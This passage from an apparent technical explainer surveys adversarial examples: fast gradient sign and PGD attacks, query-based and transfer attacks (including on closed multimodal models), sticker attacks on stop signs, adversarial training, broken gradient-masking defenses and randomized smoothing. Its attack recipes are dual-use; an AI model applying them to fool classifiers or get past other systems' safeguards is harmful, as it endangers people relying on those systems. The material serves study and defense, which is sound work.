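minimize c‖r‖ + L(f(x + r; θ), t), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1,

and searching for a suitable value of c. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. In one set of examples, AlexNet labeled all the altered pictures "ostrich". The contrast with random noise was stark. Handwritten digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1 were hardly readable, yet a network still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06, chosen by the search, brought accuracy to zero.

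This method was slow, since it ran a full optimization for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced it with a single step.

### The fast gradient sign method

Write g for the gradient ∂L/∂x, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value, and δ for the change to the image. For small changes the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δᵢgᵢ.

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible with no δᵢ bigger than ε in either direction. Each pixel contributes its own term, so the attacker can treat them separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

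x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Every pixel moves the same distance, however small its gradient, so the tiny gradients of a confident network don't shrink the step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version, which uses the loss against the target class t and subtracts the step.

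The logistic classifier from the earlier worked example had weights (2, −1), input (1, 1) and input gradient (−0.538, 0.269). The gradient's signs are −1 and +1, so with ε = 0.4 the new input is (0.6, 1.4). The score falls from 1 to −0.2 and the predicted label flips. The drop of 1.2 is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.4 × (2 + 1). No other change within the limit lowers the score further, because the method is exact for a logistic classifier.

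Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a logistic classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, a type of neural network widely used at the time, misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Both tests used ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits, which are almost entirely black and white.

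### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a change of only 0.007 can make the classifier misclassify the panda because the image has so many pixels. In a linear score w·x over n pixel values, the gradient sign change moves each term by ε times the size of its weight, always in the harmful direction. If the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε · m · n.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the average weight is 0.01. With ε = 0.007, the score moves by

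150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5,

although no single value has moved by more than 0.007. In a logistic classifier, that is enough to take the probability of the correct label from 99.5% to 0.5%.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If each pixel moves by 0.007 in a random direction and every weight has size 0.01, most of the terms cancel. The typical shift is then only 0.027, because it is proportional to the square root of n, about 388, instead of n. The attack is 388 times as strong as the noise because all its changes push in the same direction. This is why Fleuret's 1,000 random changes to a photograph did not change AlexNet's label.

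### Projected gradient descent

According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the fast method produces error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for every ε from 2 to 32 levels. Making the step sixteen times as large barely helps, probably because GoogLeNet isn't linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes a worse guide as the image moves away from it.

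The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that this causes errors with a smaller total change, because it follows the curve of the loss. The usual version is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Pick a random starting image within ε of the original.
2. Run the model forward and backward to get ∂L/∂x at the current image.
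3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Reset any value that is now more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values in the valid range for images.
5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out, then perhaps try another random start.

Step 4, the projection, keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses ε = 8 levels, α = 2 levels and ten steps, so a pixel that starts at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel goes down to 106. The fast method can't reverse like this because it computes the gradient only once.

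The 2013 attack on PDF files had the same two parts, a gradient step and a projection. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), a benchmark for defenses in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they launched many attacks from random points near real inputs and found that the attacks ended at similar maxima of the loss. They argued from this that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Their evidence is experimental and does not prove the claim. It also covers only the feasible set they tested, in which each pixel can change by up to a small limit.

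### Attacking without the weights

Someone who can only send images to a model can still estimate its gradient. The simplest way is to change one pixel value at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries per gradient for a 224-by-224 image. An early attack called ZOO worked pixel by pixel. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that ZOO has a high success rate but needs too many queries.

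*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) nudges all the pixels at once instead, in random directions. For each direction u, the attacker queries the model a short distance σ either side of the image and takes the difference in loss. With m directions the estimate, as *Output Randomization* (2021) writes it, is

g ≈ (1/2mσ) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Each term is a direction multiplied by the slope of the loss along it, so directions in which the loss rises steeply contribute most. In the toy classifier, an attacker who doesn't know the weights (2, −1) tries the direction (1, 1) and finds that the score rises by 1 per unit. In the direction (1, −1), it rises by 3. The average of 1 × (1, 1) and 3 × (1, −1) is (2, −1), which is the gradient of the score. Random directions in a large image give only a rough estimate of the gradient, but the attacker can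 use it directly in PGD. It is often good enough because, on the linear account, a change only has to point in roughly the same direction as the gradient.

This method works as described only if the model returns probabilities. An attacker can avoid most queries by relying on transfer, since inputs that fool one model tend to fool others. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute model on 100 files labeled by the target, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between digit classifiers by splitting the training images in half and building changes against a network trained on one half. When they enlarged these changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, a network with a different architecture trained on the same half misclassified 98% of the altered test digits, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random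 noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3%.

These experiments used small classifiers, but transfer attacks now work on commercial vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The attacker computes the changes on openly available models and sends the image to the closed one. This is harder than transfer between similar classifiers. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4 among its targets, found direct transfer weaker on closed commercial models and attributed this to how much they differ from the models available to the attacker.

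Attackers have nonetheless made quick progress. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites an earlier attack with a reported success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 pairs of images, each with a source image to alter and a target image to imitate. Its method succeeded 66.7% of the time on average across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method.

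A model can seem more robust than it is when it has been tested only against weaker attacks. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest earlier attack had a success rate of 25.0%, which might have suggested moderate robustness, but the new attack reached 55.7%. The improvement was much smaller on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 7.3 and 9.9 percentage points.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The attacks described so far all give the model a digital file. An attacker who alters a real object doesn't control the camera, and a change computed for one photograph often fails at a different angle or in different light. In 2017 some researchers thought this meant that real systems might be safe.

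The way around it is to optimize for many views together. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their version expectation over transformation. Let T be a collection of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of lighting and camera noise. The attacker chooses x′ to

maximize the average over t in T of log P(target label | t(x′)),

minus a penalty for visible differences. Each gradient step draws a fresh sample of transformations. They used this method to color a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. Out of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labeled 82 a rifle, 16 something else and only 2 a turtle. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 out of 100.

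Averaging over sampled views makes the attacker's problem much more like the trainer's. A sticker has to work in photographs nobody has taken yet, so the attacker has to generalize from the sampled views to new ones, just as a trainer generalizes from a dataset. Athalye and colleagues find that a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a more visible change.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the idea to stop signs. Their attacker looks for the change δ that will

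minimize λ‖M·δ‖ + N + the average over views i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ); θ), t).

The views xᵢ include real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles as well as synthetic variations. Tᵢ rotates and scales the change to match each view. The mask M confines the change to chosen patches of the sign, since the attacker can't repaint the background, and N penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty on large changes. To place the mask, the researchers first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favored altering few pixels, and saw where it concentrated. They then recomputed it for patches in those places, shaped like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them.

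They built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN recognizes 17 common American signs and scored 91% on its test set, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, scored 95.7%. For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. For the driving tests, they filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN labeled the unaltered stop sign correctly in all the tests. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label.

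| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary | From the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly altered poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling words, like graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

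Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at a 15-degree angle, LISA-CNN gave the sign with black and white stickers a 39% probability of being a speed limit sign and 30% of being a stop sign.

The experiment is far from showing that stickers can fool a car. Eykholt and colleagues knew the classifiers' weights, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With roughly random cropping, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, though most of the remaining answers were also wrong. A car's software must first use an object detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. A reply published the same year was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera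 stickers* (2019) put a sticker of faint dots on the camera instead, so an attacker would not need to touch the sign.

### Why such inputs exist

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial inputs to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but take up none of its length. This would explain how a network could do well on a test set and still have an error next to almost every test image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea by moving an image of a digit along the gradient sign direction and recording the score of each class. The scores changed almost linearly with the distance moved, ε, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial inputs therefore fill broad regions, which random noise misses because it rarely points toward them.

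Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers favor nearly linear components because they are easy to train, but in such components small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. One piece of evidence is that an attack derived from a linear approximation works. Another comes from RBF networks, whose units respond only near particular points. The attack made a small RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%. Linearity could also explain why altered images transfer between networks, if different networks all end up resembling the same linear classifier. When a maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure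 was 54.3%.

A linear model with many inputs can be fragile but doesn't have to be, because the shift is ε · m · n and the average weight m can shrink as n grows. Nakkiran gives an example with images that are all black or all white, apart from slight noise. A classifier that averages the pixels has weights of size 1/n, so changing every pixel by ε moves its score by only ε, however many pixels there are. With black at −1 and white at +1, this classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel.

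Nakkiran then trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images, with 10% of the labels wrong, until it fit nearly all of them. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's classification of almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it fit the wrong labels. The fragility here came from overfitting and was not an inevitable result of the number of pixels or the task.

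A second family of explanations attributes these errors to high-dimensional geometry. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites "Adversarial Spheres", by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. To illustrate the general idea, suppose the inputs are pure Gaussian noise with 150,528 values, each with standard deviation 1, and a classifier errs only on the 1% of inputs beyond some flat boundary. A typical input has length 388, but the boundary is only about 2.3 away from it, or 0.6% of its length. So even if a classifier rarely errs, nearly every input can be very close to one it gets wrong. The changes that fooled AlexNet in Fleuret's handout were of similar relative size. But photographs are nothing like Gaussian noise, and the calculation doesn't explain why some classifiers are much more robust than others on images of the same size.

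In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute these errors to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robust if some of that correlation survives the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. They claim that ordinary images contain many features that are useful but not robust. People don't notice these patterns, but training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label. An adversarial change then flips patterns that help the network classify ordinary images accurately.

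"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether the changes that fool a classifier contain patterns that help classify ordinary images. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each training image was altered slightly until a standard network gave it a wrong label, and was then assigned that label. A dog altered to be classified as a cat still looks like a dog, so the new training set looks mislabeled to a person. A new network trained on this set scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs when the wrong labels had been chosen at random. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training scored 95.3%.

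In a harsher version, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content of the images pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also occurs in real cats. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a much more robust classifier. These images had as many pixels as the originals, so dimension alone can't be the cause of the vulnerability.

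This view explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabeled images. Adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those images.

The replies narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images also carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the randomly relabeled images using only provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on normal images, so part of the 63.3% may not come from hidden patterns. The same test on the consistently mislabeled set gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% is better evidence for hidden patterns.

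Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others kept the correct label. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% against the correct labels because it had learned to give the visible content the wrong labels.

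In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They argued that fixing bugs won't be enough while useful but fragile features remain. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their view, because changes that taught a new network nothing also failed to transfer. Their reasoning seems logically sound to me, but it leaves open how much of any given network's vulnerability comes from bugs and how much from fragile features.

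More recent work proposes superposition as a cause. Neural networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which forces the directions standing for different features to overlap. If three features are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, raising two of them by 1 each lowers the reading on the third by 1, even if the three are unrelated. An attacker can therefore shift one feature by changing many unrelated ones, which might explain why adversarial changes look like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds it sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

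The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used synthetic data in which the researchers had chosen which features were robust. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, made the network drop exactly the non-robust features. With fewer features to represent, the network needed less superposition. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

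## Training a classifier against its own attacker

The obvious way to fix a classifier that errs on altered images is to train it on such images with the correct labels. Linden described a manual version of this in 1992, and Goodfellow and colleagues automated it in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry and colleagues introduced the version that lasted, which puts a stronger attacker inside the training loop. The harder of their two tests uses the CIFAR-10 photographs.

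### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, but Mądry and colleagues count each image at the highest loss an attacker could cause by altering it:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)].

For CIFAR-10, the feasible set S lets each pixel value change by at most 8 of its 256 levels. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. Min-max objectives like this go back to Abraham Wald's statistical work in the 1930s and 1940s. They are attractive because a value near zero guarantees a low loss for every change in S, since even the worst change gives a low loss.

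Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a deep network, so the trainer settles for projected gradient descent (PGD). One iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of photographs with their labels.
2. Move each photograph to a random point within 8 levels of the original.
3. Freeze the weights and take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, changing the pixels to raise the loss.
4. Freeze the altered pixels and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels.
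5. Move the weights one step down that gradient and throw the altered images away.

The next time a photograph comes up, the attack starts again from a new random point, against the new weights.

The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst change for the logistic classifier from the earlier examples, with weights (2, −1) and input (1, 1). It lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the score from 1 to 1 − 3ε. The class flips once ε exceeds 1/3. At ε = 0.4, as before, the worst input is (0.6, 1.4).

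For the outer step, the trainer needs the gradient of this worst score with respect to the weights. As long as w₁ is positive and w₂ negative, the attacker makes the same choice, and the worst score is 0.6w₁ + 1.4w₂. Its gradient is (0.6, 1.4), which is the attacked input, so the trainer can treat that input as an ordinary training example. The table compares a step of size 1 on the attacked input with one on the original.

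| | Start | After an ordinary step | After an adversarial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (2.269, −0.731) | (2.330, −0.230) |
| Score at (1, 1) | 1 | 1.538 | 2.100 |
| Worst score at ε = 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.338 | 1.076 |
| ε at which the class flips | 0.333 | 0.513 | 0.820 |

The adversarial step cut the size of the second weight by more than three quarters, so an attacker can gain little by changing the second input.

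Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows that the trainer can hold δ fixed while computing the gradient. Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, but this adds no term to the gradient, because at the maximum no small permitted shift in δ raises the loss to first order. Either the loss is flat in that direction or δ is already at the edge of S.

The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights and, in this simple form, that there is a single worst δ. The toy classifier violates the second assumption when w₂ = 0, because the attacker then gains nothing from moving the second input in either direction. Deep networks have kinks that violate the first assumption, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues reply that training practically never lands on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the training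 step still helps against an attacker confined to that region. This is much weaker than protection against every attack the objective covers. Their better evidence is the experimental finding that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

### Accuracy under attack since 2017

The table gives the accuracy of three copies of the same large network on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8 levels.

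| Training | Unaltered photographs | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row does better on photographs altered by the one-step attack than on normal ones, yet PGD fools it every time. The one-step attack makes such a narrow range of changes that the network learned to recognize them without gaining general resistance.

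Larger networks also did better, and a narrower network with the same PGD training scored only 79.4% on unaltered photographs and 43.7% under attack. A robust classifier must correctly classify a whole box of images around each photograph, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit every time. A larger one kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer still worked, each with a single nonzero weight, so the layer did little more than ignore pixels below a certain brightness. When Mądry and colleagues built features like these into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

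The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks progress since then. It scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD and one that uses only queries. At the same limit of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% and an ordinary network 0.0%. The top entry scores 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered photographs. It dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The scores under attack are upper bounds, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, because a stronger attack might fool a network on more images.

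The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who asked whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss to a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. They also let the constants depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion and could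 easily be far off.

They then examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

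The study was small, with three raters, all from the research team. The attack was aimed at the network, so the result doesn't show how people would do against changes designed to fool people. But it does undermine the distance rule, which assumes that a picture within 8 levels of a horse still shows a horse. That assumption nearly always holds for attacks on an ordinary network. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to alter what the picture shows, and in 32-by-32-pixel photographs, a change of 8 levels is sometimes enough to do that.

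### The price of robustness

Papers on robust models rarely report how well the same network would have done with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for the models on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, at the 8-level limit, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images is on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap is 17.5 points, or 14.0 when the designs match exactly. On ImageNet, it is 8.5 points at a limit of only 4 levels. The best CIFAR-10 defenses lose less accuracy but still score below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

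Training also takes far more computation, because each weight update needs a fresh attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *SORA* (2026) calls this demand a major barrier to wider use and finds that many less demanding methods have a large hidden tuning overhead.

One-step training takes less computation, but it can fail in a way that accuracy on unaltered images doesn't reveal. In tests reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with the fast gradient sign method kept 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4 levels. At 16 levels its accuracy under attack was zero, although it still classified 74.6% of unaltered images correctly.

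### Defenses that hid the gradient

Many other defenses looked stronger than adversarial training and needed less computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits set in each defense's paper. Mądry and colleagues' method was one of the two that didn't hide gradients, and the new attacks did not overturn its claims.

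The toy classifier shows how such a defense fails. Suppose it rounds each input to the nearest 0.5 before computing the score. Nudging an input from 1 to 1.01 no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can run the model forward as usual but leave the rounding out when computing the gradient. The gradient's signs are then −1 and +1, as before. With ε = 0.3, the input moves to (0.7, 1.3), which the defense rounds to (0.5, 1.5), for a score of −0.5. Without the rounding, the same change would have left the score at 0.1 and the label correct, so the defense made the classifier easier to fool even though it seemed to make attacks impossible.

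This trick also works on more complicated preprocessing, such as image clean-up, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that roughly imitates it. If a defense adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle averaged over viewpoints. Some defenses pass the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost zero or grows too large to use. The attacker then searches over a different set of variables for which the gradient is usable.

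Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of a hidden gradient. A single-step attack may beat an iterative one, or an attacker without access to the weights may do better than one with access. Random guessing may find errors that gradient attacks miss, or a larger ε may not make attacks more successful. The clearest sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on the changes, since an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always win. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, one attack could set every pixel to any value, yet one of the networks still got 16% of the images right because the attack was stuck, not because the network was robust.

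The remedy is to test each defense with adaptive attacks. A 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, summarized in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also includes using several kinds of attack and checking that each has run for long enough. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attacks evaded all ten detection methods in one early study and broke all thirteen defenses in a later one.

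A standard set of attacks like AutoAttack is no substitute for an attack designed against a particular defense. MeanSparse, the second entry on RobustBench, adds a component to the leading network to suppress small variations in the network's internal signals. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record, and Bunzel, who relies only on AutoAttack, calls it the most robust model. An attack that works around the added component lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

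Some researchers now run adaptive tests on their own work. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) tested a new type of classifier this way, and the classifier's accuracy on digits fell to 9% at 32 levels. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One collapsed, while another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy. Surviving a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because an attack that no one has tried could still break the defense.

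### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing offers a proof instead. The standard version comes from Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Take any classifier and show it many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If that answer wins a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, then no change to the image with a length below

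R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a share p of a normal distribution, for example 2.33 when p is 99%.

Shifting an image slightly shifts its cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still mostly overlap. The proof uses this overlap to show that the vote can't change much, however erratic the underlying classifier is. The vote changes fastest when the boundary between the classes is flat, as it is in the toy classifier, where it lies 0.447 from the input (1, 1). With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of that input get the right label 81.4% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.814) is 0.894, and R is 0.5 × 0.894 = 0.447, so the guarantee reaches exactly as far as the boundary. It also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, and it doesn't depend on whether the gradients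 are hidden.

The guaranteed distances are short, however. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and moving each by 8 levels produces a change of length 1.74 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. To guarantee that distance with σ = 0.5, the classifier has to give the same answer on 99.97% of noisy copies, even though the noise is heavy enough to push many pixels nearer the opposite end of the scale. Less noise makes the images easier to recognize, but the classifier then has to give the same answer on an even larger share of copies. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the guaranteed distance is typically smaller than changes people can't see.

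Estimating p takes many runs of the model for every image, and because p is only estimated, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The guarantee also ensures only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. The same reasoning can apply to other things an attacker might change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to changes in training labels.

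### Small changes and real attackers

All these methods assume an attacker who may change an image only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for the sake of security should give at least one convincing real situation in which those rules apply. Such a situation is hard to find for small pixel changes, because someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down. An attacker who is free to choose the photograph may not need to alter it at all. Adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to that attacker, since Mądry and colleagues' robust network misclassifies 12.7% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 4.8% for the same network after ordinary training.

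Paper ballots may be one of the exceptions. Officials can inspect the paper, so someone trying to fool the machine that reads it has good reason to keep the changes too small to notice.

A more general reply is that an attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a model that can't handle those isn't secure against anyone stronger. This is right, but it only makes resistance to small changes a minimum requirement, and meeting it may not help much against other kinds of change. Athalye and colleagues note that training against attacks that cap the change to each pixel gives only limited protection against attacks with a different kind of cap. When the kind of cap is the same, the benefit can be large, even against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the weights. In *RobustBlack* (2024), such attacks on the strongest defended ImageNet classifier succeeded at most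 12.5% of the time.

Salvatore and colleagues defend the research on other grounds, as a measure of how differently networks and people see. They started from random noise and used gradients to collect images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10 to 20, depending on the method of measurement. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space of images, then any picture of a dog lies close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes, but even the best had far more dimensions per class than real photographs do. This argument doesn't need a real attacker, but it gives up the claim that the work is about security.

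Many practitioners would rather protect the whole system. A car can check a sign against a map and watch it over many frames, and a building can require a badge as well as a face. An extra check helps more when it relies on something the attacker can't change by altering the image, such as the map or the badge. A detector that looks at the same image as the classifier may add little, because the attacker can include it in the search, which is how the ten detection methods were bypassed.

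The same choice comes up for chatbots and other general-purpose systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". It cites a study that found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 production systems, but reports that developers' work on robustness has made such attacks take significantly more effort. One newer defense gives the model more computing time when it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) notes that, even with the most computing time tested, a vision version of OpenAI's o1 still failed against 39% of attacks. It finds that extra time helps most when training has already made the model somewhat robust.

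## A trained opponent that beats a fixed Go program

Someone attacking an image classifier can edit its input directly, but an opponent in a game can only make legal moves, and the resulting positions also depend on the other player. Such an opponent can still attack a program whose weights are fixed. The best-known program attacked this way is KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human but loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

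### Robots that win by falling over

Early attacks on game-playing networks altered the networks' inputs, as attacks on classifiers do. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that such changes fooled networks playing four Atari video games. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, objected that a real attacker can rarely edit what another agent sees. A pedestrian, for example, can change a self-driving car's camera image only by doing something in front of the car.

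They therefore let the attacker control one player in a two-player game and froze the other. The rules T determine the next state of the game from the current state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action v. Once the victim's behavior π is fixed, v depends only on s, so the attacker faces a one-player game with its own rules:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(s).

Reinforcement learning can train the attacker to play this game by adjusting its network through trial and error to earn more reward. This does not require access to the victim's weights.

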